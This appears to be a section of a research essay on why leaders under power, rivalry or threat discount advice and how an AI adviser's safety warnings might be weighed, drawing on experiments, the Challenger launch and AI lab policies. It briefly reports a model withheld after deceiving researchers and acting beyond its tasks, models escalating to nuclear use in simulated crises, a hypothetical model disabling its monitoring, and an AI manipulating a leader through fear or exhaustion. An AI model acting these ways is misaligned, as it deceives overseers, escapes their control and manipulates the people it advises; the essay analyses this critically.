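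In the third study, 254 adults from an online panel guessed the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote for two minutes about a time when they had power, some about a time when they lacked it, and a control group about their recent meals. Everyone rated their confidence and then saw another participant's supposed guesses, which were the right answers rounded to the nearest dollar. The last column of the table applies the weight each group gave the advice to the leader in the example above.

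| Group | Confidence (1 to 7) | Weight of advice | Leader's final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low power | 3.90 | 0.28 | 9.8% |
| Control | 3.96 | 0.26 | 9.4% |
| High power | 4.32 | 0.19 | 7.3% |

The high-power group gave the advice significantly less weight than either of the other two groups. Its members were also more confident, although the first guesses of the high-power and low-power groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. In this illustration, none of the three weights would make the leader halt. Ordinary reluctance to take advice is already enough to prevent a halt, and power moves the leader further from one.

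Confidence explained only a small part of the effect in that experiment. When See and colleagues added it to the regression, the standardised effect of power shrank from −0.16 to −0.14. Confidence explained more in the fourth study, where the effect shrank from −0.21 to −0.11. The 126 students in that study estimated tuition fees at seven American universities and received earlier students' real answers as advice, some good and some bad. Those who had written about having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for those who had written about lacking it.

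The abstract describes the more powerful participants in the fourth study as less accurate. Their final estimates were off by $10,015 on average, compared with $8,748 for the low-power group, but the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086). The evidence that power reduces accuracy is therefore weaker than the evidence that it reduces advice taking.

Writing about power for a few minutes only weakly resembles running a country. The first study came closer to real leadership by surveying 208 people who were about to start a business degree, most of whom still had full-time jobs. Participants rated their own power at work, and an average of four coworkers per participant rated how open that person was to other people's opinions. With gender, time spent working together and ratings of leadership held constant, each extra point of power on a six-point scale was associated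 with an openness rating 0.05 points lower. The difference between the bottom and top of the scale was therefore a quarter of a point, or about half a standard deviation. Without those adjustments, the correlation was only −0.09 and not significant.

The participants had an average age of 28 and seven direct reports, and they mostly rated discretion over pay, hiring and decisions. Someone who has commanded an army for twenty years may be harder to advise. Long experience could also make a leader easier to advise, if it has taught them which advisers to rely on.

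*Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) used four experiments to test a stronger claim, that people who feel powerful discount advice from experts as well as from novices. If this is true, making an AI adviser more expert would not be enough to get powerful people to listen to it. But Gino is an author of this paper, so readers should check Many Co-Authors to see who collected the data before relying on it. The studies by See and colleagues are safer evidence that power reduces the weight people give to advice, though they do not compare expert advisers with novices.

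### Rivalry and threat

Research on auctions may help explain how a race affects judgment. In *Towards a competitive arousal model of decision-making* (2005), Ku, Malhotra and Murnighan studied live and online auctions in which people paid more than they had meant to. The researchers proposed that rivalry, time pressure and an audience excite bidders, who then care more about winning than about the price.

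Leaders of competing AI companies, or of states in a standoff, often face all of these conditions. But the auction research involved no advisers, so it can't show whether excited people give advice less weight. It fits better with a change in the threshold for stopping. A bidder who decides beforehand to stop at $500 and then pays $700 has not necessarily misjudged the object's worth. Similarly, a leader in a race might accept the AI's estimate of a 30% risk but no longer be willing to stop at an earlier limit of 10%. More persuasive evidence for the estimate would not help, because the leader already accepts it.

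In *Threat-rigidity effects in organizational behavior* (1981), Staw, Sandelands and Dutton reviewed research on individuals, groups and organisations. They argued that people under threat consider less information and fall back on familiar responses, while organisations concentrate control at the top. This can work well if they have met the danger before. If the danger is new, the familiar response may be wrong, and they have stopped looking for the information that would show this.

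According to this theory, people are likely to miss information such as an AI's warning about an unfamiliar danger. The experiment with the threat of tear gas is evidence against this, because students switched to their partner's answer more often when they felt threatened, even if they outranked him. However, they were choosing between patterns on a screen and had no familiar plan to fall back on, unlike a leader with a war plan prepared years in advance.

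Concentrating control could also increase an AI adviser's influence. If a leader stops consulting ministers and officials but still consults an AI system, fewer advisers would compete for the leader's attention, and the AI's advice would matter more, whether it was good or bad.

### The Challenger launch

The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger is a well-documented case of leaders setting aside a warning under pressure. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers investigated it and published its report in June 1986.

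On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, held a conference call with NASA. The forecast for the next morning's launch was unusually cold, and the engineers feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would stiffen and let hot gas through. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the seals on the coldest flight so far.

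NASA had already postponed the launch several times, and its managers on the call challenged the recommendation. One said he was appalled by it, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff left the call to talk among themselves for about half an hour. A senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Two engineers kept objecting, but the managers decided without them, then returned to the call and recommended launching. The next day, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven people on board died.

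The commission found that the officials who gave final approval for the launch did not know that Thiokol had first advised against it, or that its engineers still objected. These officials could not give the warning any weight because it never reached them. The managers on the conference call did hear it, and their reaction led Thiokol to withdraw it.

An AI that advises the top decision-maker directly might avoid the first failure, which depended on several layers of management. It could still repeat the second by giving way to an annoyed principal, as Thiokol's managers did and as flattering systems do.

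The case provides little evidence about emotion. Nobody measured how anyone felt that night, and witnesses described it only after they knew how the flight had ended. A manager who says he is appalled may be angry, or may simply think the evidence is poor. There were grounds for thinking so, since seals had also been damaged on a flight in warm weather. A single disaster also cannot show how often pressure leads people to dismiss good warnings, because no commission investigates the launches that went ahead despite a warning and ended safely, or those that managers called off for no good reason.

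### AI in simulated crises

How AI models behave under threat affects whether a leader would get a warning at all. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models played the leaders of states in simulated nuclear crises. The paper likens Claude's management of escalation to sophisticated human behaviour in a crisis, finds an optimism bias like human wishful thinking in GPT, and describes Gemini as a Machiavellian schemer. If these differences carry over to giving advice, two leaders in the same crisis could receive opposite recommendations because they used different models.

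*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which five models went through a simulated 14-day crisis. They chose from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a conflict. All five escalated at the beginning and were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation afterwards, in some cases to nuclear weapons. Those models are old, and today's may behave differently.

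With an adviser like that, the danger would instead be that the leader listened too much, and anything that made the leader give its advice less weight would make the world safer.

*Managing Escalation* also questions whether AI's speed and lack of emotion are advantages, as people often assume. Leaders in a crisis sometimes need to slow events down so that tempers can cool, and they need to imagine how the other side feels. An AI that produces a full plan of attack within seconds makes it easier to act before doing either. If it gives a warning just as quickly, the leader at least hears it before deciding.

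No official received advice in either work, so the two works do not show whether officials would give less weight to advice to hold back than to advice to act. A leader could also respond differently to an AI colleague than an AI does to a simulated enemy.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies sometimes heed a caution during a race. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Reuters reported that month that Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests.

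OpenAI had been planning to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was supposed to be a big improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. But in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive the company's researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

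This is evidence that competition does not stop a company from heeding warnings. It is weaker evidence about AI advisers, because the warnings came from tests and staff. A manager can ask to see what a model did in a test, but an AI that puts the chance of a future disaster at 30% has nothing comparable to show. OpenAI's leaders also had a commercial reason to listen, since customers do not want software that deceives them and ignores instructions.

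OpenAI also gave up fairly little by halting. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the announcement, so it was still competing with its rivals. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the next models, followed on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement. The company had held back one product while it continued to develop others. The chief executive in Forethought's example faces a harder choice, because the safety team there wants the company to stop making its models more capable while its rivals continue.

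Nothing published about the decision shows how the people who made it felt, or whether they would have decided differently if a competitor had been a day from launching. In the terms of the halting example, the evidence was strong and the threshold was low. It is harder for a safeguard to work when the evidence is uncertain and the threshold is high.

### How much weight AI advice on safety deserves

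A leader who dismisses an AI's warning is making a mistake only if the warning deserved more weight than the leader gave it. Researchers can measure an AI's accuracy on questions with known answers, but they can't know whether a new model will turn out to be dangerous until it is too late to heed the warning.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) addresses a related question, whether AI models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better, taking the judgment of experienced researchers as the standard. An AI model wrote the proposals. Researchers scored them alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals whose scores were far apart and which researchers had scored with strong confidence.

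The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice on 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%. The margin of error for each model is about 10 points either way, and almost all the models were too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing. These included Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best available at other kinds of work. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers.

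The human figures are not high either. Researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of comparisons before discussion, and the estimate reached 77% after they had talked and the team had dropped the less clear-cut pairs. A leader who asks a human expert for a quick opinion instead of the AI may not get a much more reliable one. One *TASTE* reader on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered view. If so, the test may underrate both.

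Choosing between research proposals is also a different task from warning a leader about an order. An AI might be poor at the first and good at the second, for instance because it can read every test log from the model involved. Some evidence suggests that the format matters, as Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Still, a rough calculation shows how useful accuracy around this level would be.

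Suppose the AI says only "halt" or "go ahead", and is right equally often whether the danger is real or not. If it is right 60% of the time, a call to halt multiplies the odds of disaster by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A leader who had put the chance of disaster at 2% should then raise it to 3%, still short of the 10% needed to halt. A warning from an adviser who is right 77% of the time should raise it to 6.4%. A warning would justify halting on its own only if the adviser were right at least about 84.5% of the time.

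By this reckoning, a leader who goes ahead despite a warning from an AI of unproven judgment may be acting reasonably, without being swayed by stress or pride. But the result depends heavily on the leader's own starting estimate of 2%, and leaders in a race have strong motives to start too low. If the 2% is wishful thinking and a calmer person would have started from 5%, a warning from the adviser who is right 77% of the time should raise the estimate to 15%, and the leader should halt.

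Warnings can also add up. Two advisers who are each right 77% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, should raise a leader's estimate of the risk from 2% to 19%. If the advisers were each right 60% of the time, it would take five to pass the 10% threshold. Five copies of the same AI don't count as five separate advisers, because they have the same training and will tend to make the same mistakes. An AI's warning therefore deserves more weight when engineers who have looked at different evidence are worried too.

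## Ways to get cautionary advice weighed under pressure

Anger, time pressure or commitment to a plan can lead a decision-maker to discount a reliable adviser's warning. Researchers have tested several ways to reduce such effects, but mostly on related problems, such as trust in a stranger or overreliance on AI. None of the experiments below tested how leaders respond to warnings in a real crisis.

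### Naming where a feeling came from

If people mistake an unrelated feeling for a judgment about the adviser, pointing out where the feeling came from should correct the mistake. In *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore (2003) describe their first tests of this idea, published in 1983. Students wrote about a happy or sad event in a small, soundproofed room. Some had heard that the room made people feel tense and depressed. Sadness lowered students' ratings of their lives much less when they could blame the room for it. Explaining away a happy mood made no difference to their ratings.

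The other experiment in their 1983 paper, which compared sunny and rainy days, has not held up. *Rain & Happiness* (Simonsohn, 2015) cites an Australian survey with 90,000 observations and an American one with a million, neither of which found that weather affected life satisfaction. The 1983 experiment found a gap of 1.7 points on a ten-point scale between sunny and rainy days, more than the gap between people who had married in the past year and people who had lost a spouse. Simonsohn adds that this does not refute the wider theory.

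Keltner, Locke and Audrain tested the theory without relying on the weather in *The Influence of Attributions on the Relevance of Negative Feelings* (1993). People who traced their feelings to a specific situation were more satisfied with unrelated parts of their lives than people who traced them to general causes or to themselves.

Yip and Côté studied anxiety in *The Emotionally Intelligent Decision Maker*. In their second experiment, 132 people prepared either a speech or a grocery list, and the researchers told half of each group how the task might make them feel. Everyone could then ask for information about a flu-shot clinic, and the researchers described declining as the riskier choice. According to Knowledge at Wharton, among anxious people who were poor at understanding emotions, only 7.3% took the risk if they hadn't been told how the task might make them feel, compared with 46%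 of those who had. The groups were small, so these percentages are imprecise.

The explanation made those people less cautious. A leader who was heeding a warning because of unrelated worries might likewise dismiss it once someone pointed out where the worries came from. The adviser also has to identify the source correctly. Côté told the Rotman School of Management that anxiety caused by the decision itself is useful information and may be a sign to be careful.

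In the study closest to advice taking, Dunn and Schweitzer found that a short message about film clips stopped students' moods from affecting how much they trusted a stranger. Adding such a message takes little effort, but it would probably help little, since the effect of incidental anger now looks small or absent. There is better evidence that anger at the adviser is a problem, but the remedy does not apply there because, as Gino and Schweitzer point out, people cannot correctly blame an earlier situation for an emotion that the present one caused.

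Timing may matter too. Schwarz and Clore suggest that angry people usually know why they are angry, and that anger may affect unrelated judgments most after it has faded into an irritable mood with no obvious cause. If so, when a leader has quarrelled with someone in the morning, an adviser should mention the quarrel in the afternoon, once the leader has stopped thinking about it.

### Deciding or waiting before seeing the advice

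Designers of AI tools use "cognitive forcing" to make people think before they accept an answer. The best-known test is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, in which 199 people looked at photographs of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient and was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button, or wait 30 seconds before they saw it.

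When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing conditions chose the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% of those who saw the suggestion immediately and 49% of those who had no AI. But over all the questions, people in the forcing conditions did no better than those who saw the suggestion immediately (57% against 56%), so they must have done slightly worse when the AI was right.

These designs make people rely less on an AI, but a leader who ignores a sound warning relies too little on advice. Deciding before hearing the advice may make that worse, because it gives the leader a position to defend. In three studies reported in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012), people estimated quantities from other people's opinions. Those who could not form their own estimate first were more accurate but less confident, so they did not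 notice their advantage. A leader who has already given an order cannot go back to having no view of their own, which is a reason to consult the adviser before drafting the order.

In an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, answering before seeing the AI's advice limited overreliance under time pressure but took 14 seconds longer per case. Cao and colleagues found that people with less time to reconsider followed an AI's suggestion less often. A leader who decides first and then has only a minute to read a warning is therefore poorly placed to change course.

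Waiting has a different drawback. Half an hour may be enough for a leader to calm down, but cortisol can stay high for more than an hour after a stressful event. If people play down bad news during that period, as the experiment on triclosan suggests, a leader could return from a short pause while still inclined to discount a warning.

Results since then are mixed. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks. Questions about a plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance most, without making the work feel harder. Users found questions about what would happen if a step changed more helpful, and combining both kinds seemed ineffective or even harmful. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce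 bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing increased people's bias towards the AI's answer.

An adviser could instead ask the leader beforehand what evidence would be enough to stop the plan. This would commit the leader to a standard rather than an action. None of these experiments tested this approach, but hospitals and AI companies use something similar.

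### Rules agreed in calm conditions

People under stress struggle to work out what to do, but they may still recognise a situation and follow steps they agreed on earlier. Arriaga and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, tested this with 17 operating-room teams and 106 simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest. Each team had checklists for half of its emergencies and worked from memory for the rest. Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with the checklists and 23% without them. Nearly all participants (97%) said they would want the checklist used if they were the patient.

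This is the strongest result for any of the remedies, although the teams knew they were in a simulation. Hospitals may gain less in practice. Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 hospitals in Ontario that had introduced a different checklist for routine surgery. The death rate was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that could be due to chance. Some staff may have ticked the boxes without doing the checks.

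Doctors largely agree on the steps for treating a cardiac arrest, but there are no agreed steps for deciding whether to launch a strike or train a more powerful model. A leader can still set a stopping rule in advance. In the previous section's example, the leader would halt if the chance of disaster were above 10%. Writing down that limit makes it harder to raise quietly once a rival appears.

This rule does not stop the leader from underestimating the risk. The stressed leader in that example estimated the risk at 8.4% after hearing the AI's warning, and would go ahead without breaking the rule. A better rule would depend on something other people can check, such as a failed safety test or a risk estimate above 10% from two independent teams.

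AI companies have published rules of this kind. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires models with "critical" capabilities to have safeguards during development, not just before release. But OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says it will first confirm that the risks have changed, and will publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

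The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that unilateral commitment and kept a narrower one to delay development in some circumstances. Anthropic argued that it would not help for one company to stop if less careful developers carried on.

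That argument may be right, since a rival who would exploit a delay can justify a higher threshold for halting, as the previous section showed. But a leader who simply hates to lose would also find it attractive, and a rule offers little protection against that if its author can rewrite it during the race. One possible safeguard is to require a fixed waiting period before any change takes effect, along with approval from someone who is not running the project. However, this would also make the company slow to correct a bad rule.

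### Fewer warnings, with a reason and an alternative

An AI adviser might also have more influence if it objected less often, because people learn to ignore an adviser who raises many false alarms. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested a selective adviser on 455 people who each made eight financial decisions. For half of them, the AI advised on every decision. The other half were told that it would advise only when its input was likely to help, and it stayed silent on two of the eight.

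Among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance, 53.3% of those whose AI advised selectively switched to its recommendation on the last two decisions, compared with 38.2% of those whose AI always advised. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% with the selective AI and 73.4% with the AI that always advised, a difference that could be due to chance. Leaders probably resemble the first group, because power tends to make people more confident.

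The result may be due as much to the selective AI avoiding needless disagreement as to its silence. On the two decisions where it said nothing, the other AI recommended the alternative to a predetermined answer, even if the person's own choice was just as good. Wolczynski and colleagues chose the silent decisions at random, and all the advice was sound, so the experiment cannot show what happens when an AI stays silent about a real danger.

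To compare that drawback with the benefit, suppose a leader initially puts the chance of disaster at 2%, will halt if it rises above 10%, and knows each adviser's record.

| Adviser | Warns when the danger is real | Warns when there is none | Leader's estimate after a warning | Real dangers prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkative | 90% | 40% | 4.4% | None |
| Selective | 60% | 5% | 19.7% | 60% |

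The selective adviser misses four in ten dangers but prevents more than the talkative adviser, whose objections give the leader no good reason to halt. An adviser who could cut false alarms without missing more dangers would do better than either.

What a warning recommends also matters. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 critical care physicians to treat hypothetical patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An AI gave each physician one recommended treatment, a few options to consider or a few to avoid. A panel of five specialists had already rated the possible treatments.

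| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians did significantly better when given one recommendation than when told which options to avoid, though neither group differed significantly from physicians without advice. The recommendation was often poor, but many physicians then chose a similar, better treatment. Some wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient. 23 participants said they would rather see what to do than what not to do.

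Cautionary advice can have too much influence as well as too little. When the AI gave the physicians a poor list of treatments to avoid, the share who chose a treatment on the list fell from 15.5% to 4.1%, so the AI steered some of them away from good treatments.

These results favour a warning that proposes an alternative, such as "wait two days and repeat the test", over "don't launch". The Challenger engineers gave a minimum temperature but no alternative date. However, the adviser has to work out an alternative in time, and a bad one may discredit a good warning.

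Reasons help most when the leader can check them quickly. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance on an AI only if checking its answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A line from a test log would be easier to check than a long argument about strategy.

A well-made warning is no use if the leader has picked an adviser who rarely objects. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), people read responses from several AI advisers and later chose advisers for new tasks. When they chose, their preferences shifted towards advisers that recommended decisions in line with their own values. These results show which advisers people preferred, not whether advice changed their minds.

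### Influence through fear

An adviser who wants more influence could also frighten the leader. If the reported effects of anxiety are real, a frightened leader would rely more on the advice and be less able to judge it.

Suppose an AI honestly puts the chance of disaster at 20%, and the leader again starts at 2% and halts above 10%. If the leader gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.36, which Gino and colleagues reported for neutral participants, the leader's own estimate rises to 8.5% and the leader goes ahead. If the weight is 0.51, as it was for anxious participants, the estimate rises to 11.2% and the leader halts. The AI could change the decision by describing the disaster more vividly, without giving new evidence or a false number.

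Frightening people into taking advice works equally well when the advice is bad, even if it might look acceptable when the advice is a wise call to halt. An AI could frighten a defence minister into striking first by dwelling on what the enemy might do overnight. The evidence that anxious people are worse at judging advisers comes from data that nobody can check, so the size of the danger is uncertain. Frightening people could also backfire if the stress makes them play down bad news.

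An accurate report of a serious danger is frightening, so an adviser cannot always avoid causing fear. Under AI developers' rules for their models, whether influence is acceptable depends on how it works. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's account of how its models should behave, allows appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant, but not techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. If the model would not be comfortable disclosing its influence, the document treats that as a warning sign. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibits models from steering users towards the models' own agenda, including by psychological manipulation or selective emphasis.

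By these standards, an AI may tell a chief executive that a model disabled its monitoring in 3 of 200 tests and that this could lead to disaster. It must not describe only the worst case, leave out the 197 uneventful tests, or delay the warning until the chief executive is exhausted and easier to sway. Cases between these are harder to judge, because any short warning leaves something out and an adviser who believes the danger is grave will naturally put the worst facts first. One practical check is whether the chief executive, once calm, would still accept the wording after learning why the AI chose it.

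The other remedies can have the same problem. Telling leaders that they are "only angry" may discredit a sound objection. In the 2021 experiment on meals, people who had to wait saw a message saying the AI was processing the image, but the delay was deliberate. A deployed system could impose the same pause and give the real reason for it.

The two companies have similar rules on disagreement. Under the *Model Spec*, an AI that thinks a conversation is heading against the user's long-term goals should say so briefly and respectfully. Once the user understands the concern, the AI should respect their decision. Under *Claude's Constitution*, the model should likewise point out when a course of action seems mistaken, while leaving the decision to the principal. The model may also openly refuse to take part in something it considers wrong.

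A brief objection suits a leader with little time, and avoids the repetition that teaches doctors to ignore alerts. But the condition that the leader understands the concern is hard to meet in a crisis. A leader who says "noted, go ahead" after two seconds may have weighed the warning or may not have read it. The AI could ask the leader to state the main risk in a sentence before the AI proceeds, which would take a few seconds and show whether the leader had understood the warning. But if it kept asking until the leader gave up, it would be using the leader's exhaustion to get its way.
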